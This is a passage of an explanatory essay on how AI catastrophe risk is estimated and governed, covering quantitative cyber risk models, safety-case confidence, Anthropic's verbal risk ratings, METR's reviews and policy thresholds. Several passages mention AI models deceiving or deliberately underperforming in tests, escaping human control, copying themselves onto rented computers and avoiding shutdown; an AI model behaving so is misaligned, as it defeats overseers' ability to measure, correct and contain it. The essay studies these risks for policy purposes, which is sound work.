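The probability of an AI catastrophe depends on the precautions people take, just as future emissions, for which the IPCC refused to give probabilities, depend on climate policy. The IPCC could still describe a future without new climate policies and estimate the warming in it. This is harder for AI because companies make their systems more controllable partly to make them more useful, so nobody can say what a future "without precautions" would look like. Two people who both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% may be assuming very different efforts to prevent it.

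The two new barriers affect the method that restored trust in reactor estimates. The NRC could use a pump's failure rate because the next pump of that kind would fail about as often. How often one AI model misbehaves is weaker evidence about its successor, which may be more capable and trained differently. Researchers have also seen some deception in leading models, so a low rate of misbehavior in tests could mean either that a system is safe or that it hides its faults. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can test for, with help from other AI systems. If they are right, AI developers may in time have something like the pump records, but if not, more testing could make people more confident without improving the estimates.

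Forecasts of smaller events avoid most of these barriers, and Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI milestones. But questions that are easy to check often leave out what matters. In 2024 more than 1,300 forecasts on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity as good results on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and such results don't even show whether AI will replace workers.

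## How do AI companies and their overseers use risk estimates now?

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone can settle these arguments. In late 2026 they mostly test what the model can do and describe the remaining risk in words such as "low". Some researchers want to replace these words with probabilities, using methods adapted from reactor safety. Governments have begun to ask for risk assessments but mostly have not specified how companies should make them.

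### A risk model for cyberattacks

A company's safety framework typically sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and lists the precautions the company will take when a model crosses them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (December 2025) that capability is only the source of a risk, and that the harm also depends on who attacks, whom they attack and what defenses they meet. Their method, developed at the nonprofit SaferAI, tries to estimate the harm itself. They worked out the details mainly for cyberattacks.

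Standard lists of attackers, targets and types of attack can combine into 560 scenarios, so the analysts start by choosing a small set of plausible ones, favoring those that have happened before or that AI would change most. They then split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.

Next they estimate these quantities for attackers who use little or no AI, relying on past incidents where they can, and ask a specialist to review the figures. To test this review, the team gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, though the test involved only one expert and three false figures.

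To add the effect of AI, the analysts pick a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for AI models, that resembles a stage of the attack. They rank the tasks by difficulty and choose about five. For each one, experts imagine a model that can reliably solve that task and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. They then estimate how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop the malware it needs. These estimates link benchmark results to probabilities, so when a new model comes out, the analysts can use its score to get a probability without consulting the experts again.

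The experts follow a variant of the Delphi method in which they discuss their first estimates before revising them. For each quantity, they give a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest.

An invented example shows how the estimates combine:

| Quantity | Without AI | With the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 15 |
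| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 30% | 50% |
| Chance of spreading through it unnoticed | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of locking the victim's files | 20% | 40% |
| Successful attacks per year | 6 | 54 |
| Yearly damage at $5 million each | $30 million | $270 million |

None of the five estimates more than doubles, but the damage rises ninefold. Errors in the estimates multiply in the same way.

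The real method uses ranges and simulates the result many times. Each run takes all its figures from a single expert, so the high estimates of someone who is worried about every stage are kept together. This avoids a fault in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, whose simulation mixed answers from different people and so produced too few high totals.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their model. It ignores some links between quantities, though more criminals would presumably try an attack that had become more likely to work. It also favors kinds of attack that have happened before, which they defend on the grounds that they look only a year ahead. Their ranges cover uncertainty about average damage and leave out rare, enormous attacks. They expect to underestimate total harm when a few events cause most of it, and catastrophes are the clearest example. A scenario in which an AI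 system escapes human control has no version without AI to start from.

The method also needs benchmarks that the best models still partly fail, because a test that every new model passes doesn't distinguish between them. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research could already no longer distinguish between new models.

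### Too few experts

Estimating the risk in one scenario can involve dozens of quantities, each considered at five levels of AI capability. Murray and colleagues found that this takes up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the relevant kind of crime, and few people know both. The NRC's reactor panels took months, but the reactors, unlike AI systems, stayed the same in the meantime.

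The team therefore tried using language models as experts. It had one model write profiles of five cybersecurity specialists, including a "red team operator" who is paid to break into companies' systems. A language model then answered in the role of each specialist, and the analysts averaged the five answers. When the model estimated the effect of the same AI systems from each of two benchmarks that test similar skills, the results differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. Its estimates also closely followed the trend in the estimates of one of two groups of human experts.

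Consistency is the easier test to pass, as it was in the Stanford interviews. Five roles played by one model are also much less informative than five people, because each role draws on the same knowledge and repeats the same mistakes, which averaging doesn't cancel. Cooke's seed questions would be a better check, and a language model could easily answer hundreds of them. The analysts would have to use questions whose answers became known only after the model's training, since otherwise it might remember them.

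*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts considered what else is missing. Murray and Lohn are among the co-authors, so the list of problems comes partly from people who want such methods to succeed. The paper finds no consensus on what the state of the art is. The open questions include how to structure a risk model, how many scenarios are enough, how finely to divide them, how to elicit probabilities, how to judge a finished model, and who should build and check it.

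Reactor engineers could list in advance most of the ways a plant might fail. Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this for a general-purpose AI system, which people use for almost anything and which can fail in ways that hide the error. One response they describe is to give risk levels in broad bands and record every assumption. Bands suit the quality of the evidence better than exact figures do, but they may not show a company whether a new safeguard halves the risk, because the lower risk can fall in the same band.

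### Confidence in a safety case

A company can also argue that a system is safe enough without estimating the harm. A safety case is a structured argument for such a claim, with evidence for each part. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) studies one whose main claim is that releasing an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two smaller claims support it: that the system, even without safeguards, would not make conventional attackers more effective, and that it creates no risk of new kinds of attack. Further claims and test results support those.

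No such argument is certain, so a decision maker will want to know how far to trust it. Barrett and colleagues express confidence in the argument as a probability and compare it with a forecaster's record. If a forecaster says that tomorrow will be sunny, and such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20, the confidence in that forecast is 95%.

To get confidence in the main claim, they first assign a probability to each part of the argument. If all the parts must hold and are independent, the probabilities multiply. For a fragment with seven parts, they found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. A more cautious rule adds up the doubts, and seven doubts of 0.7% also total about 5%. If the company were only 95% sure of each part, its confidence in the whole would drop to about 70%. For 95% confidence in an argument with 100 parts, it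 would need 99.95% in each.

Barrett and colleagues conjecture that such confidence would be very hard to reach, especially where a part depends on a judgment about the future. O'Hagan's finding that people are overconfident in their 95% ranges supports this conjecture.

A company could strengthen its case by supporting the same claim with two separate arguments. If each has an 80% chance of being sound and they are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one is sound. But both could fail for the same reason, like the two reactor pumps. Suppose both rely on test results, and half of each argument's 20% chance of failure comes from a 10% chance that the model deliberately did badly in the tests. The chance that at least one argument is sound then falls to about 89%.

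The company could instead make a weaker claim, such as that the chance of damage above a stated amount is below a stated level. It could be more confident in this claim, but it would then need a risk estimate of the kind Murray and colleagues are trying to produce.

Barrett and colleagues also used language models as the expert panel so that outsiders could repeat the procedure and read the reasoning. Despite their doubts about the numbers, they think assigning them improves a safety case by making its builders look for weak points. They recommend bringing in people from outside the company to find flaws. Similarly, the clearest benefit of the CIA's 1969 trial was a record of where the analysts disagreed.

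A safety case can have many gaps and still reach a true conclusion, so low confidence in the case doesn't mean that the system is probably dangerous. Outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports have repeatedly found gaps in the reports' arguments while agreeing with their conclusions.

### What does "low" mean?

Anthropic publishes reports on the risk of catastrophe from its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". A later Anthropic report used almost the same words. In August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", as ai.rud.is reported.

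Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with a chain of claims, each graded in words. For example, it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that shows up everywhere and nobody has noticed. If a model does have it, the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report also contains a review of the assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, which is a questionable choice because the argument is about whether Claude can be trusted.

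If "somewhat likely" means 60%, prevention fails 40% of the time. American intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" for 5–20%, which would put the chance of an unprevented catastrophe by this route at 2–8% if every misaligned model attempted one. The climate panel uses the same phrase for 0–10%, which would give 0–4%. Few people would call an 8% chance of catastrophe low, so Anthropic presumably has much smaller numbers in mind, either for "very unlikely" or for the chance that a misaligned model would attempt a catastrophe. Readers can't tell from the wording what those numbers are.

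It is also unclear what "low" applies to. Bowman and colleagues were rating actions that "substantially contribute" to a later catastrophe, which are more likely than the catastrophe itself. Several of the August claims are about expected harm, which depends on an outcome's severity as well as its probability. The rating covers only the models Anthropic had by July 15, 2026. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that AI causes extinction within a decade, but this doesn't contradict the "low" rating because Hubinger's estimate covers every company's future models.

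Whether a precaution is worth taking can depend on the missing number. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a precaution costing $1 billion would prevent it. If "low" means 1%, the precaution avoids an expected loss of $100 billion, and the company should clearly take it. If "low" means 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $100 million, which is less than the precaution costs. A change from "very low" to "low" is also hard to interpret without numbers, because the risk could have doubled or risen a hundredfold.

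Sherman Kent's colleagues at the CIA could at least have looked up a probability word in his table. Aviation has gone further. Murray and colleagues point out that American rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. An airline and an inspector both know this limit, even if they disagree about whether a part meets it.

Describing a risk as "low" has an advantage over giving a single number. If Anthropic wrote "0.3%", many readers would take it for a measurement, as they did with the Reactor Safety Study's poker odds. A range such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100" would avoid that and tell readers more than "low".

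### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of these reports. In May 2026 it examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR 2026). The argument drew on a survey about the use of the models inside the company. METR thought the survey was weak evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the wording could sway people. Anthropic had also counted one missing reply as a "no". METR had found in its own earlier research that it was hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys. People who answer a staff survey usually aren't trained for it or taken through their reasoning, as the NRC's experts were.

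METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They based their guess mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Those limits will be a weaker reason for reassurance as models become more capable, even if the safeguards stay as good as they are. The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

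The review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing. Examples left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

METR got much more access for its next reviews, in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public could see less of the basis for this judgment than before. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.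 METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk.

So outsiders have to take METR's judgment largely on trust. The NRC's study of five reactors kept its experts anonymous but published their reasoning, so other engineers could check each assumption. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written before the November reviews, Ajeya Cotra of METR argues for the same openness in AI. She thinks the companies' claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify, and that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers could then judge the evaluators too, and a company would gain less from hiring a friendly one. But as Anthropic's redactions illustrate, a detailed account of how far AI speeds up research may help competitors speed up theirs.

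### What governments ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign it commit to modeling how their systems could cause large-scale harm and to estimating the risk. The code accepts estimates in words, so a company can comply without stating a probability. Jackson and colleagues note that the code requires "state of the art" methods without defining them. They also find that California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, and the commitments that developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul leave the methods mostly undefined.

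According to Cotra, the misalignment incidents of 2026 led to much discussion of having third parties evaluate safety cases and audit whether companies follow their own safety policies. Cotra thinks this work is valuable but warned in September that talk of auditing was putting "the cart before the horse", because there were no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI.

An auditor can still do useful work without settled methods, such as checking whether a company monitors its models as it has described. But to judge whether the remaining risk is "low", the auditor would have to ask the company what it meant by the word.

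## What can policymakers do when the estimates differ by a factor of 250?

Officials who get numerical estimates instead of verbal ones may find that the numbers differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study of 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, the skeptics' initial median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.1%. The concerned group's was 25%, 250 times as high. Neither group's estimate changed much after eight weeks of reading and discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so further explanation would probably not close the gap.

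Estimates in other fields differ by even more. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, cite two estimates of the chance that laboratory work on dangerous flu strains will start a pandemic. Both came from the same simple model, but they differ by a factor of more than ten million.

### When the gap changes the decision

Suppose a measure would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. At the skeptics' 0.1%, the measure avoids an expected loss of 0.001 × 0.1 × $10 trillion = $1 billion. At the concerned group's 25%, it avoids $250 billion. Whether they disagree about the measure depends on what it costs:

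| Cost of the measure | Break-even probability | Skeptics (0.1%) | Concerned group (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 0.05% | accept | accept |
| $10 billion | 1% | refuse | accept |
| $300 billion | 30% | refuse | refuse |

The disagreement matters only when the break-even probability lies between the two estimates, which here means a cost between $1 billion and $250 billion. Officials should therefore calculate the break-even probability before they pay for more debate about the estimates.

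Inside the contested range, averaging the estimates doesn't help much, because the result depends on the method. The ordinary average is about 12.6%, which would justify spending up to $126 billion, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.8%, which would justify only up to $18 billion. Policymakers may do better to split the measure into parts and judge each one separately. For example, a $10 billion program might include a reporting rule that costs $100 million and cuts the risk by 2%. Even at the skeptics' estimate, that rule is worth $200 million.

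A government that has already set aside money for AI risk, and only has to choose how to spend it, doesn't need to know the probability. Removing 5% of the risk for $1 billion is better value than removing 10% for $10 billion, whether the risk is 0.1% or 25%. But both groups must agree on what each measure would achieve, and they may not. Someone who thinks a restriction would make AI more dangerous will oppose it however little it costs.

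The weakest part of the calculation is the price it puts on extinction. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. World output is now over $100 trillion a year, so the first year of such a collapse would cost about ten times the $10 trillion assumed above. If the loss is $100 trillion, the $10 billion measure breaks even at a risk of 0.1%, which was the skeptics' initial estimate.

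Valuing each of eight billion lives at $1 million would make the loss $8 quadrillion, and the skeptics should then pay up to $800 billion for the same measure. Almost any measure would pass a cost-benefit test at that valuation. But economists usually derive the value of a life from the money people accept for small changes in their own risk of dying, and it is doubtful that this value applies when everyone dies at once. The calculation also leaves out people who would never be born. It is therefore more trustworthy for a disaster that most people survive.

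Some of the skeptics did not think their low estimates justified inaction. One wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

### What the number is for

Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, distinguish using a probability to weigh costs against benefits from using it to rank risks or to coordinate the work of different groups. Weighing costs against benefits needs the most accuracy, though often only enough to tell whether the true probability is above or below the break-even point.

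To rank risks, policymakers only need to know which are more likely. Rowe and Beard quote an estimate that an asteroid has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing extinction in any year, which comes to less than 1 in 100,000 by 2100. The skeptics' figure for AI is more than 100 times higher, so both groups should rank AI above asteroids. Nuclear war is harder to rank, because one estimate of the chance of an accidental war between the United States and Russia runs from 0.001% to 7% a year, and such a war might not be an existential catastrophe.

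Policymakers need the least accuracy when they use estimates to coordinate, because the parties only have to accept a common figure or a bound. Both groups in the 2023 study put the risk at 0.1% or more, which may be enough for them to agree on sharing reports of AI incidents.

An estimate made for one purpose can mislead when used for another. In his 2006 review of climate change, the economist Nicholas Stern assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction to decide how much weight to give future generations. Over a century that compounds to almost 10%, but Stern was not trying to forecast extinction. Rowe and Beard also warn that officials may take a very wide range of estimates to mean that nobody knows anything and then ignore the risk. If the upper end of the range stays high as evidence comes in, that is a reason to pay more attention.

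### Limits on estimated risk

A government could avoid case-by-case calculations by setting a risk threshold, a limit on how likely a given harm may be. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, a company whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

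*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several arguments for using such thresholds. A threshold concerns the harm itself, and it can use the same units for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that a company doesn't spend heavily on one and neglect the other. It also leaves companies free to choose their precautions. Most importantly, the acceptable level of risk is settled before a company has a finished model it wants to sell.

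The drawback is that somebody still has to estimate the risk. If the limit for AI catastrophe were 1%, the concerned group would put the risk at 25 times the limit, and the skeptics would put it at a tenth of the limit. A company that must stay under a limit also has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise using risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them, mainly by helping to decide which AI capabilities should require extra precautions. They think regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limits, because setting them involves weighing harms against benefits.

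In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to follow this advice. Laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and the paper uses the $1 billion figure as its benchmark. The researchers calculated that a company whose model can carry out a network attack by itself would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

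That percentage depends on guesses, including that cybercrime without AI would cost $500 billion a year. If the true cost is $100 billion, the limit rises to about 7.5%, and if it is $1 trillion, it falls to about 0.75%. The laws' $1 billion also refers to one incident, whereas the calculation adds up a year of attacks. However, the finding that fully public access would exceed the benchmark holds across the whole range, so the uncertainty doesn't affect that decision. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to support any number.

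### Commitments triggered by capabilities

The thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks mostly concern what a model can do, so applying them doesn't require estimating how likely a catastrophe is. OpenAI's framework gives a model its "Critical" cybersecurity rating if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI paused work on its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*).

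OpenAI released the model about a month later (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). It was the first model the company had rated Critical. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and wrote working attacks on them. The trigger caused a pause without anyone having to agree on a probability first, but OpenAI wrote the rule, judged whether the model met it and decided when to resume.

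Triggers also suit evidence that both camps accept. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions whose answers would change people's minds by 2030. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said such a finding would increase their concern, and the concerned group would worry less if there were none. But the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair from the two camps only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

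The main weakness of voluntary triggers is that keeping the promise puts a company at a disadvantage to its rivals. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain the company's reasoning that if it stopped alone, less careful developers could take the lead. The old policy had also given the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have been so burdensome.

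Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to think that honesty about constraints is better than a promise nobody will keep. The new policy keeps existing safeguards and adds regular risk reports, but a pause would have alerted governments more effectively than a report can. Anthropic's own account, as the blogger thezvi summarizes it in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is that the thresholds had not produced agreement about how much risk its models posed, especially in biology.

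Companies also choose different triggers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that their frameworks differ in thresholds, in how often they test and in whether a company might delete a dangerous model or only pause its development. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. California's law punishes a developer for breaking its own framework, so a company with weak triggers has fewer obligations that the state can enforce.

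Anterola and colleagues propose a shared minimum standard for cyberattack risk, under which extra safeguards would apply once a model can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network. GPT-5.5 had already done so in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, both some months before the proposal appeared. The rule would have to specify how much computing power the test uses, because a model that fails every time with a small amount may succeed with more. Nobody could enforce the rule without a regulator that can demand the evidence.

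### Plans that work in many futures

A government can also look for measures that would help in many possible futures, whichever is most likely. Dutch flood planners and the US military already plan for robustness in this way. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives Britain as an example of planning around a specific threat instead. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans did not anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms.

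Britain's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. The skeptics' estimate of 0.1% by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is about 1 in 77,000 a year. That would just meet the likelihood threshold, but anyone who expects the danger after 2028 would still have to leave it out.

Policymakers who plan for robustness still have to judge probabilities. One common rule is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose a $300 billion measure would certainly prevent a $10 trillion catastrophe. A government that refuses the measure could regret losing $9.7 trillion, while one that buys it could regret losing at most $300 billion, so under this rule the government should buy it. The answer would be the same if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion, even though the measure is worth its price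 only if the chance is above 3%. In this case, using the rule implicitly favors the concerned group's position.

Mengesha and colleagues apply robustness to response capacity, or what a government could do once a crisis begins. They ask officials to imagine, for instance, that an unreleased model has copied itself onto rented computers. Who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and what law would let it order the machines shut down? Officials can answer these questions without knowing how likely the event is. Britain already reviews 23 national response capabilities in a similar way, and the United States once used 15 planning scenarios to derive a list of response capabilities.

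In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 possible government capabilities against four kinds of scenario: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack. Organizing the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule. When only decisive measures counted, both ranked much lower, and containing an AI system already in use came first. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government with half of them might be little better off than one with none.

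These ratings are preliminary because the team made them itself, with at most two ratings for each judgment. Choosing which scenarios to include also implicitly assigns probabilities. Twelve of the 15 American planning scenarios concerned terrorism, and the resulting list favored counterterrorism capabilities. The method doesn't determine how much to spend.

Still, the first steps the paper recommends are cheap. Governments could name a lead agency for each type of crisis and check their contacts with AI companies and allies before a crisis. These steps probably cost less than the skeptics' break-even amount, and they would help with the smaller AI disasters that even superforecasters consider likely by 2050. But emergency powers over computer networks could be abused, and preparing to respond would help much less in a catastrophe that leaves no time to respond, so it can't replace prevention.

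### Procedures that carry over

Officials who still want probabilities, and who ask about the strength of the evidence on each side as Lohn advises, can borrow five procedures from the older cases:

| Procedure | How it could work for AI |
|---|---|
| Define the event | Ask for the chance, by a set date, of an incident that meets the 50-person or $1 billion definition in state law |
| Split the question | Ask separately when AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond |
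| Use independent sponsors | Pay for two studies by teams with different backers, and have outsiders explain any difference |
| Publish the disagreement | Report 0.1% and 25% with the reasons for each, and show which decisions change |
| Score near-term questions | Record forecasts of incidents and test results, and publish the scores |

The four parts in the second row are the main points on which the two groups in the 2023 study differed. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI will outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The study also illustrates the third row, because Open Philanthropy paid for it and Open Philanthropy staff helped to find members of the concerned group. This doesn't make the results wrong, but it gives a skeptical legislator an easy reason to dismiss them.

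Other procedures don't carry over to AI. Beard and colleagues point out that Cooke's method can't show who is good at forecasting events that have never happened. The 2022 tournament gave no sign that scores on near-term questions can show this either. Failure records and months-long panels worked well for the NRC, but they suit AI badly because companies replace their models so quickly.
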